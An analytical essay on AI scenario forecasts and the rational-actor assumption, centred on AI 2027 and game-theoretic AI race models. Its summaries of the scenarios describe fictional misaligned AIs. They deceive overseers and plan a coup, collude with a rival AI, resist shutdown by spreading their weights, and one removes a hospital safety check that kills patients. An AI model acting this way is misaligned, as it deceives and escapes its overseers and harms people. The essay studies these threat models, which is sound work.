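# AI scenario forecasts and the assumption that governments and companies act rationally

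## Scenario forecasts and the meaning of a rational actor

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story of one possible future, written either to predict events or to test a plan. The best-known one about artificial intelligence is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, which follows AI companies and the American and Chinese governments through the building of superhuman AI. The writer of such a story has to work out whether each government or company would race its rivals, steal their work or sign a treaty. Writers usually do this by treating each one as a rational actor, meaning one that chooses the option it expects to serve its aims best, given its beliefs.

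In practice this is several assumptions at once, and they can fail separately.

### From RAND to Shell

Aligica, in *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios*, credits the modern scenario method to Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank. Kahn wrote hypothetical sequences of events "for the purpose of focusing attention on causal processes and decision-points", and he insisted that they were not predictions. He saw another advantage in scenarios: writing one makes analysts deal with details they could skip in an abstract argument, including the influence of individual political personalities.

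The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took up the method around 1970. Pierre Wack, who ran its planning group, described in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) how his team considered what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so Iran would stop trying to sell more oil and push for higher prices. Wack attributed this to "the logic of national interest" and added that he and his colleagues would do the same in Iran's place. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would leave oil in the ground. By reasoning from these interests, the planners correctly predicted a supply crisis, but they tentatively dated it to 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. It came earlier, in the autumn of 1973, because of a political event, the oil embargo.

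Wack wrote that account himself, twelve years later, so he probably made events look neater than they were. But he admitted that at first no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the scenarios, so even the company that made the method famous did not act as a single decision-maker.

### Predicting, exploring and recommending

People now use the word "scenario" much more broadly than Kahn did. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) reports more than two dozen definitions. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. It remarks that Kahn would not have called the first, predictive type a scenario.

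AI scenarios have been written to predict, to explore and to recommend. *AI 2027* gave its goal as "predictive accuracy" and denied that it was recommending anything. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is exploratory. It tells five stories without likelihoods and states plainly that they are not predictions. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is also exploratory, with five stories that have two endings each. The Centre's staff chose nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether at least twenty countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. From the 512 possible combinations, they discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, later wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario that does make recommendations.

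The role of the rational-actor assumption depends on the scenario's purpose. In a prediction, it is a factual claim about how the US or Chinese government will behave, and events can refute it. In exploratory work, the writer can assume rationality in one scenario and drop the assumption in the next. In a policy recommendation, the assumption mainly helps guard against wishful thinking, since a plan is weak if it relies on a rival overlooking its own advantage.

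### One story against a spread of dates

A forecaster who is uncertain about a date gives a probability distribution, with a percentage for each year and the remainder on "later or never". A story can show how events unfold, which a distribution doesn't, but it follows a single path. It is therefore awkward to write in a story that the United States nationalises the AI industry with 38% probability.

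To date the story, the author has to choose one year from the distribution. That year could be the mode, which is the single most likely year, or the median, which is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. For AI milestones the mode tends to come earlier, because a breakthrough cannot happen before today but can be delayed by decades, which gives the distribution a long tail on the late side only. Suppose an event has a 15% chance of happening in any year if it has not happened already. The most likely year is then the next one, at 15%, compared with 12.75% for the year after and less for each later year. But the median falls in the fifth year, because the total chance is only about 48% after four.

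The 2027 in AI 2027 was a mode, meaning the single most likely year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its authors' medians for artificial general intelligence, a term it uses for roughly AI that matches top human experts across intellectual work. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 their medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively. Several newspapers compared the old mode with newer medians, which made the forecasts seem to have changed more than they had. Lifland also explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that shifting the finished story by a year or two would have been a lot of work.

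A scenario can make politics look too smooth even if its author has no particular faith in anyone's rationality, because an author who always writes down the most likely next step leaves out unlikely events. Lifland gave the example of some wild event with a 3% chance each month. Such an author would leave it out every month, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A leader's sudden death, a cabinet resignation or an overnight policy reversal could each be an event of this sort. The team tried to correct for such omissions, and Lifland thought they probably had not gone far enough.

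### What the assumption contains

Decision theorists define a rational choice exactly. The actor has a set of options, a probability for each state the world might be in, and a number for how much it values each outcome. It picks the option *a* that makes this sum largest:

Σ p(s) · u(a, s), added up over all states s

Here p(s) is the probability the actor assigns to state s, and u(a, s) is the value it places on the outcome of choosing *a* in that state. If s includes a rival's action, the option with the highest expected value is the actor's best response to what it expects the rival to do. The players are in equilibrium if each one's choice is a best response to what the others actually do.

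This is a fairly weak requirement, because an actor can meet it with foolish or cruel aims and badly wrong probabilities. The formula also assumes a single actor and covers only one choice. An author who wants to work out a government's conduct from its interests, over several years of a story, needs four conditions to hold.

The rational-actor assumption includes unity, the idea that a government or company acts as a single mind. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that the maker of government policy is a conglomerate of large organisations and political players. He explained the American blockade of Cuba in three ways: as strategic calculation, as organisational routine and as bargaining among officials. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval. Only unity failed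 in this case, since Moscow's aims had not changed and the officers had their own reasons. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The models are safer as a reminder of what to look for than as a forecasting method.

The aims also have to be stable. A new president who cares more about growth and less about safety than the last one will reverse policy, and the Government Office for Science describes roughly that shift in American AI policy. Each president may still be acting rationally given his own aims, even though the government's aims have changed.

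A rational actor can still have inaccurate beliefs. Wack noticed that Nippon Steel and the French firm Usinor behaved quite differently because they saw the steel market differently, and judged that each "acted rationally, given its worldview". A government that thinks superhuman AI is forty years away will sensibly decline to fund a race to build it. If that estimate is wrong, a scenario that assumes the government understands the stakes will mispredict its behaviour.

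The last condition is best response, which means that the actor makes the move that serves it best against its rivals, given its aims and beliefs. A leader fails this condition if they want a treaty, know that a public insult will sink it, and deliver the insult anyway in a fit of temper. Of the four failures, only this one is irrational in the strict sense.

The distinction matters because critics often treat the different failures as one. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* advises scenario writers to keep asking whether the world they describe is in equilibrium. It accepts that real actors may miss their best move, for instance through ignorance or poor coordination, but asks writers to state the reason openly. A reader commented that the test "goes out the window" with President Trump, citing tariffs, incoherent export controls and decisions that seem to come from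 ego or whim. The reader may well be right about the test, but only the last of these examples is plainly a failure of best response. Tariffs can serve aims that economists dislike, and export controls are likely to be incoherent when factions work against each other.

Defenders of rationality can make any act look rational by assuming strange enough aims. If a leader loses a treaty by delivering an insult, they can say the leader valued the insult more than the treaty. To keep the claim testable, they have to infer the leader's aims from something other than the act itself, such as earlier statements, budgets or orders to subordinates.

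### Rational disasters and reasonable reversals

The four conditions do not guarantee a good outcome. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states would ever fight, since war brings losses to both sides and they should be able to find a settlement both prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the puzzle with Strongland, which has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 70 to Strongland and 10 to Weakville, so both would be better off with any split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90.

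Fearon found two obstacles that can still stop rational states from reaching such a deal. The first is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. The second is that states may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Suppose Strongland is a year away from an AI that would raise its chance of victory to 99%. After that, Weakville would expect to lose more than it gained from a war, so Strongland could demand the whole prize. Strongland can promise not to, but nothing would enforce the promise. Weakville therefore does better to attack now, for an expected value of 10, than to wait and get nothing. The countries go to war even though both are united, steady in their aims, correctly informed and playing their best moves. The essay treats this inability to commit as the larger of the two reasons to fear a pre-emptive war before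 some state builds superintelligence.

The converse error is to call a government irrational because it repeatedly changes course. Political volatility is frequent or abrupt change in who decides, what they want or what policy is, and people with consistent preferences can produce it. Suppose three advisers settle AI policy by majority vote. The security adviser ranks a state-backed race first, a negotiated limit with the rival second and leaving the companies alone last. The diplomat prefers the limit, then leaving the companies alone, then the race. The free-market economist prefers leaving the companies alone, then the race, then the limit. The race beats the limit by two votes to one, the limit beats leaving the companies alone by two to one, and leaving them alone beats the race by two to one. Policy can therefore cycle indefinitely, depending on which pair of options comes up for a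 vote, without any adviser changing their mind. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. From abroad, the government would look as if it did not know what it wants, and in a sense that is correct, because the decisions come from three people with different preferences rather than a single decision-maker.

It matters to a forecaster which condition has failed. An election calendar can help predict when aims may change, and a good briefing can correct a false belief, but neither is much help with a leader who acts on impulse. Assessing an AI scenario therefore requires asking which of the four conditions it assumes Washington, Beijing and the companies meet, whether their conduct supports those assumptions, and how much the date or the ending would change if one of the conditions failed.

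## How AI 2027 decides what governments and companies do

*AI 2027* follows the fictional American company OpenBrain, its Chinese rival DeepCent, and the US and Chinese governments. Humanity's survival depends on perhaps half a dozen political decisions. The scenario describes who knew what, and when, in enough detail to check how rationally people would have to act to make each decision.

### Asking what would happen next

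The team wrote the scenario by starting from the present day and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They write in *AI 2027* that they were not aiming for any particular ending. They arrived at the "race" ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending, which branches off in October 2027, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

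The two endings should not be given equal weight as forecasts. The team found the race ending most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they decided in advance that humans would stay in control, then looked for the most likely path to that result. A president's sensible behavior in the slowdown ending is therefore weaker evidence of how the team expects presidents to act.

The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, companies and sometimes the AIs, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance. Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security. None is about how governments make decisions, although the security supplement bears on the theft of AI models. The supplements therefore explain why AI outdoes the best human programmers in March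 2027, but not why the President sides with one adviser over another. The team considered its forecast much less well grounded after 2026, when most of the big political decisions happen.

*Inference Magazine*'s review of *AI 2027* quotes one of the scenario's authors, who called it a conservative position in which trends continue and "nobody does an insane thing". That is close to an explicit assumption of rationality, but a modest one, because actors can still be ignorant or self-interested, as they often are in the story.

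### Beijing commits itself

At first the Chinese leader stays out of the race. He has long preferred manufacturing to software and distrusts software companies. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has only about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, or "compute". Hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can't ignore the race any longer, and he gives in and begins to nationalise AI research. Over the following year the companies pool their ideas, data and chips in a collective led by DeepCent, with a new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there.

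This step requires the leader to correct his beliefs in mid-2026, after being wrong for years, and it requires unity and stable aims from then on. According to a footnote, there is some friction because certain companies don't want to hand over all their compute, but the site's share of new chips passes 90% by the end of the year. Later, no faction talks the leader out of the project and no economic crisis diverts the money.

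China's leaders face a harder decision about when to steal OpenBrain's work. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI) of one model. It can probably do this only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leaders must either take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to get it.

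In AI 2027, China can try to steal Agent-1 immediately or wait for Agent-2. Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research by 50%, and Agent-2 speeds it up by 200%, which is four times the gain. If the extra speed is all that matters, a rough estimate that ignores the months of use China loses by waiting favors waiting as long as the later theft is more than a quarter as likely to succeed as an immediate one. In the scenario, China waits and steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

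The attempt to steal the model depends on all four conditions. The party leaders, spies and hackers act together, they keep the same aim, they know what the model can do because they have had people inside OpenBrain for years, and they time the theft well. No other human government in the story comes as close to the textbook rational actor. Russia faces much the same problem and also tries to steal the model, but it has waited too long and infiltrated the wrong places.

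### Washington learns late

In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials that same month out of self-interest. The executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company, and it might be angry if it found out about Agent-2 some other way.

AI 2027 reduces the American government to the President and his advisers because events move too fast for Congress and the courts. According to a footnote, both are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's material as a readable story, drew a similar conclusion in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He thought that if things go this fast, there won't be time for safety legislation, and the outcome will depend on the companies' leaders, safety researchers and ordinary staff. Both conclusions assume this pace. If the same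 progress took five years, Congress would have time to hold hearings and pass laws, and the country would hold at least two federal elections in that time.

In AI 2027, only about 50 officials know what Agent-2 can fully do. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, below whatever crisis is happening. A staffer writes a memo with options that run from business as usual to full nationalisation. The President defers to his advisers, who are tech industry leaders, and they tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He adds some security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, but China steals Agent-2 before they make a difference. He retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which achieve little because China has already disconnected its main site from outside networks and hardened its security.

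In AI 2027, the President doesn't understand what is at stake, and the people he relies on have a financial interest in the decision, so the government is hard to describe as a well-informed, unified actor.

In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US national security establishment would come to take superintelligence seriously and that some form of government AI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence safely, but he didn't insist on formal nationalisation and thought the companies might work with the government much as defence contractors do. His forecast depends on officials understanding the stakes and agreeing on a large response within a few years. *AI 2027* assumes less of the government, which increases its control one step at a time, usually after something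 has gone wrong, and merges the American projects only in the slowdown ending.

Some of the security measures that follow the theft are sensible, and others are self-defeating. Everyone working on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance within two months. While imposing this requirement, OpenBrain sidelines or fires people who sympathise with AI safety, in case they become whistleblowers, and so loses some of the staff most likely to spot a dangerous model. One spy remains. Britain has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines "deployment" as release to outsiders, so the British government learns nothing about the models the company uses internally.

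By August the White House understands that AIs are doing most of the AI research. The President asks whether the AIs are on America's side, and OpenBrain assures him that they are. His officials believe they must keep going or lose catastrophically to China. They draw up plans to seize the data centres of trailing American companies under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry, and ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Diplomats study an arms control treaty, but the administration prefers to extend its lead. China, which has 10% of the world's compute compared with 70% for American companies, makes overtures about a treaty without success.

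If OpenBrain's AI were as obedient as the company claims, turning down a treaty while ahead could be a best response for the government. The claim is false, so the government's mistake is believing it. Its aim of beating China hardly changes.

### Six votes to four

In September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI that is better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. The safety team finds signs of this and wants to stop using the model, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

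Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders call for a pause. A nervous White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to run OpenBrain jointly. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts but backs down when employees protest. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that lets the company continue at nearly full speed.

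The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two of the ten members would have to change sides to reverse the outcome, and AI 2027 doesn't identify them. Public pressure and the committee's own fear of misalignment lead it to slow down, though the public backlash comes before the vote in both endings.

Assuming that the committee members are rational wouldn't determine how they vote. Suppose one member believes that slowing down would raise China's chance of winning the race by 40 percentage points, and considers a Chinese victory half as bad as an AI takeover. If a takeover counts as a harm of 1, slowing down has an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. She should vote to continue unless doing so adds more than 20 points to the chance of a takeover. A colleague who shares her beliefs but considers a Chinese victory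 only a tenth as bad as a takeover should vote to slow down if continuing adds more than 4 points. If both conclude from the evidence that the added risk is 10 points, they will vote on opposite sides without either making an error. The choice between the endings can therefore depend on what the members value and who appointed them.

### Wishful thinking on both sides

After the race vote, OpenBrain's leaders apply some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and they persuade themselves that the problem is gone. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. In November the Chinese leader, badly frightened by the case that advanced AI may be misaligned, offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President there is no reason to stop while he is winning, and he nods in agreement.

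AI 2027 doesn't explain why China then tolerates the refusal, even though its leader believes the United States could soon bring down his government easily. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, in which a declining side may do better to fight now than to wait. Alexander made the same argument on Astral Codex Ten, writing that a country about to come second has a strong incentive to do something drastic, perhaps to strike the leading country's data centres, although the same fear could also make a deal possible. In the race ending, China doesn't get a pause and doesn't attack. A full best-response analysis would have to give considerable weight to an attack.

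The leaders in the slowdown ending are not especially wise either. The President merges the leading American AI projects, and the heads of the trailing companies go along partly because they get a place in the new structure. Some of the people now in charge fantasise about taking over the world, and some of those hold back because they fear their allies would betray them. In December 2027 American and Chinese diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but they do nothing because neither country wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the other's promises. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, and the Chinese leadership "succumbs to wishful thinking" and approves a remedy that sounds good to everyone in the room. In February 2028 an honest AI adviser includes a compromise with China among the President's options, but he chooses to race.

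The charge that *AI 2027* assumes perfectly rational governments is mostly wrong about their beliefs and only partly right about their unity, but it is more accurate about the stability of their aims. Officials in the story are often ignorant and sometimes venal, but their aims are very steady. The President wants to beat China from early 2027 until the AIs give him a treaty in July 2028. He only tightens chip export controls, and never trades them for a concession on another issue. He doesn't fall out with OpenBrain's chief executive over a personal slight. The chapter on late 2026 leaves out the midterm elections.

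*Inference Magazine*'s review of *AI 2027* makes the opposite criticism, that the leaders are too reckless. When Agent-5 promises a decisive victory over China, the Oversight Committee is "jubilant". The reviewer thinks nobody would be, because great powers want to keep the balance between them stable, and even the perception that one side could escape deterrence would frighten both. Each would have an interest in verifying what the other could do.

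The early nuclear age gives this objection some support, though it is only one case. Alexander mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, but the United States never did, despite having a nuclear monopoly for four years. The reviewer also assumes that leaders would see the danger clearly, whereas the committee in the race ending gets its information from an AI that is deceiving it. The objection is more persuasive against the President's choice in the slowdown ending, where his adviser is honest and has warned him that racing could lead to nuclear war.

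### The AIs as ideal strategists

Of the characters in *AI 2027*, the AIs come closest to meeting the four conditions that formally define a rational actor. The scenario treats hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 as a single character because, according to a footnote, the collective is far more uniform than any human organisation and much less prone to factions. Agent-4 still has conflicting drives, but it builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans. It considers an open coup, judges that people could still shut it down, and decides to wait. The team had the least evidence about how such systems would behave, and compared forecasting them to predicting the chess moves of a much better player.

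Both endings of AI 2027 depend on a bargain between AIs. In the slowdown ending, China's DeepCent-2 secretly tells its American counterpart, Safer-4, that it doesn't care about China and asks for an offer. The two AIs agree to divide the resources of space according to their relative strength. Since neither trusts the other, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the treaty, and chips that can run only that AI. Both countries then replace their old chips in stages, under inspection. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight that 30% of its own machines as well as everything the other side has. This would solve Fearon's commitment problem, because states normally have no one to enforce their agreements, and here the enforcer would run on their own hardware. In the race ending, two misaligned AIs use the same arrangement, and humans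 can no longer hope that one will keep the other in check.

Gatlen, a writer on LessWrong, doubts that two AIs could make such a deal. The weaker AI can't tell whether the smarter one is designing the successor honestly, and an AI's values may be too entangled with the rest of it to extract and blend with another's. Gatlen suggests a simpler bargain, a lottery that deletes one of the AIs. Suppose a fight had a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of Agent-5 winning and a 10% chance of DeepCent's AI winning. A lottery with odds of 80 to 20 in Agent-5's favour would double each side's chance of survival. But as Gatlen points out, the loser would have to let itself be deleted, since no stronger party exists to force it.

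Gatlen admits knowing only a little about verifiable contracts, and a superintelligence might get around these difficulties. Still, the plot relies heavily on the AIs' skill as negotiators. If they failed to reach a deal, the two AIs might fight, or one might expose the other to its human owners.

### One American company or several

Gatlen also objects to the scenario having a single leading company in each country. Other American companies could learn from OpenBrain's released models and hire its staff. The best researchers are scarce, which keeps the companies close in capability. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also have enough political weight to make a president hesitate to favour one competitor.

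In an answer that Gatlen quotes, Alexander says that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead. He says the team expects AI progress to become so fast that a small lead in time turns into a big gap in ability. In the story, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027, so a company one month behind is more than four years of ordinary progress behind.

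Gatlen then asks why DeepCent counts as a close competitor when the other American companies don't. In the scenario, DeepCent has a stolen model and most of its country's compute. That can explain why it is two months behind rather than six, but not why two months is close, because at OpenBrain's pace two months is more than eight years of ordinary progress. The other American companies together own about half of the world's compute, two and a half times as much as OpenBrain. Before October 2027, their only political move is to push for regulation that would slow OpenBrain down, and the President sides with OpenBrain.

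The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. All three hurry, because a company that slows down loses to its American rivals, whatever China does. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their AIs reason in a code that humans can't read, since it is more efficient. Elaris, which sells itself on reliability, at first sticks to readable reasoning, although this slows it down more and more.

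Political events also differ from the original. In mid-2027 NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. Congress, which acted too slowly to affect events in the original, passes a law that requires companies to submit their most advanced models for national security testing and authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. After the leak about Agent-4, the President orders OpenBrain's and Elaris's AIs to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but officials judge that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has it shut down.

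He can do so partly because Elaris has another AI almost as good. In the original scenario, stopping Agent-4 meant stopping frontier AI in the US. More competitors can therefore make a race more frantic but also make it easier to stop the most dangerous one. Competition alone may not explain the shutdown, though, because the AI Futures Project also assumed a somewhat more competent government and a slightly easier alignment problem. Agent-4 also resists the shutdown by letting Chinese hackers copy it beforehand, then spreading its weights across the internet and offering its services to dozens of governments.

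### Reversing a decision

The committee's vote is the only decision that AI 2027 shows going both ways. The vote determines whether humanity survives, but it changes the arrival of superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028 in the slowdown ending. The superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher arrive on the same dates in both endings because both come before the vote.

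An earlier decision about security could have changed more. In early 2026 OpenBrain's security staff want better protection for the company's models, but OpenBrain mostly blocks measures that might slow down research. If it had accepted the delay, the milestones would come somewhat later, and the theft of Agent-2 might well fail. DeepCent would then probably be at least six months behind in October 2027, and the committee could no longer be told that China is only two months behind, which is the main argument against switching off Agent-4. The slowdown ending would become the more likely one. But China would also be weaker and more frightened than in the original scenario, and hawks in Beijing would have a better case for moving against Taiwan.

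## Race models with rational players and with players who err

Economists and philosophers use race models to study arguments like the one for keeping Agent-4 running, that China is close behind. In these models, each player trades safety against the chance of building advanced AI first. The modeller gives the players aims and options, then works out what each would do if it chose its best option and expected the others to do the same. The modeller has to write down the rationality assumption, so it is fairly easy to change it and recalculate.

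### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. If µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and taking fewer precautions helps little.

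The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

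Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If all the teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

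s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every possible precaution. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With µ = 2, they take all of them, and the chance of disaster is zero.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Its average payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is big enough. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes 30% of the possible precautions and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

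There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability *x*. It then chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more talented teams are more careful. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
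| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows nothing treats a close race as one possibility among many, so it has much less reason to cut corners than a team that knows the race is close. In the last row, public information can still be safer than private information, when enmity is low and talent matters little.

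This model is a reason to doubt that well-informed governments would behave more safely. *AI 2027* is close to the public case, since China has spies inside OpenBrain and the Oversight Committee knows how far behind DeepCent is. But the model only varies what the teams know about capability. The teams always know exactly how dangerous their own choices are. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders persuade themselves that a dangerous AI is safe, so better information about that risk might well make them more careful.

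### When rational states would hold back

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise the view that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. They write that their analysis "will model states as rational actors acting according to defensive realism", meaning that states care above all about their own survival. They take this assumption from the case for racing without defending it. From the same case they take the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and they argue that if both assumptions hold, a race is self-defeating.

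If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. The rival might hold off if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. An AI that could overpower every army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people who ran it could use it to carry out a coup at home.

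Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their payoff table fits their argument only if the column player's number comes first.) With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival also holds back is more than 1/9, so inspectors could miss a good deal of cheating without ruining an agreement.

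They accept that a state concerned only with survival might still race. Suppose the United States thinks its own project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally disastrous. Racing is then the better choice. The case for restraint therefore depends on being able to lower that 20%.

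Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for a selfish state to pause. Two states each choose to race or pause. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. The variable σ measures technological uncertainty. When σ is small, a slight lead or a short sprint can almost decide the race.

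For two equally capable states, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give two thresholds for *C*, about 1.6 and 8.9. Below the first, each state races whatever the other does. Between them, the states are in a trust dilemma. Above the second, each pauses even if the other is racing. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chance of winning less.

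The outcome can differ when one state is ahead. Suppose σ is 0.1 again and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Both are rational and fear the same catastrophe, but the laggard gains more from racing.

If a catastrophe means human extinction, estimating its harm at nine times the value of winning is not extreme. It is less clear that governments would rate the harm that high. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 onwards. But a government can found a safety institute and still race. A state that "pauses" in the model can also still win, so the model in effect compares careful development with careless development.

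"We treat nations themselves as rational actors," they write in their list of limitations. They add that real policy results from many smaller games within each country. In the United States, for instance, the ruling party wants to win the next presidential election, which may lead to decisions against the country's long-term interest. They leave such games to future work, so the model assumes that each country acts as one.

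In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that care only about profit and can change their speed of AI development at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company's speed is between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate, β, with its rival's.

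The companies can "pace", meaning that both advance at speed *g* and never get ahead of safety research. If both race instead, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g*, and each company's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the risk of disaster, suitably averaged over the race, is lower than this, both do better by racing, so permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. If its rival will race in any case, a company gains (1 − *g*)α by racing too, because it loses (1 − *g*)β whatever it does. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the risk exceeds (1 − *g*)α. When the risk is between these two thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

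With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a risk of 0.9, in which one company has a small lead and considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then pace, slowing down leads to permanent safety. If the rival will keep racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing throughout, so it races and gains about 1.5%.

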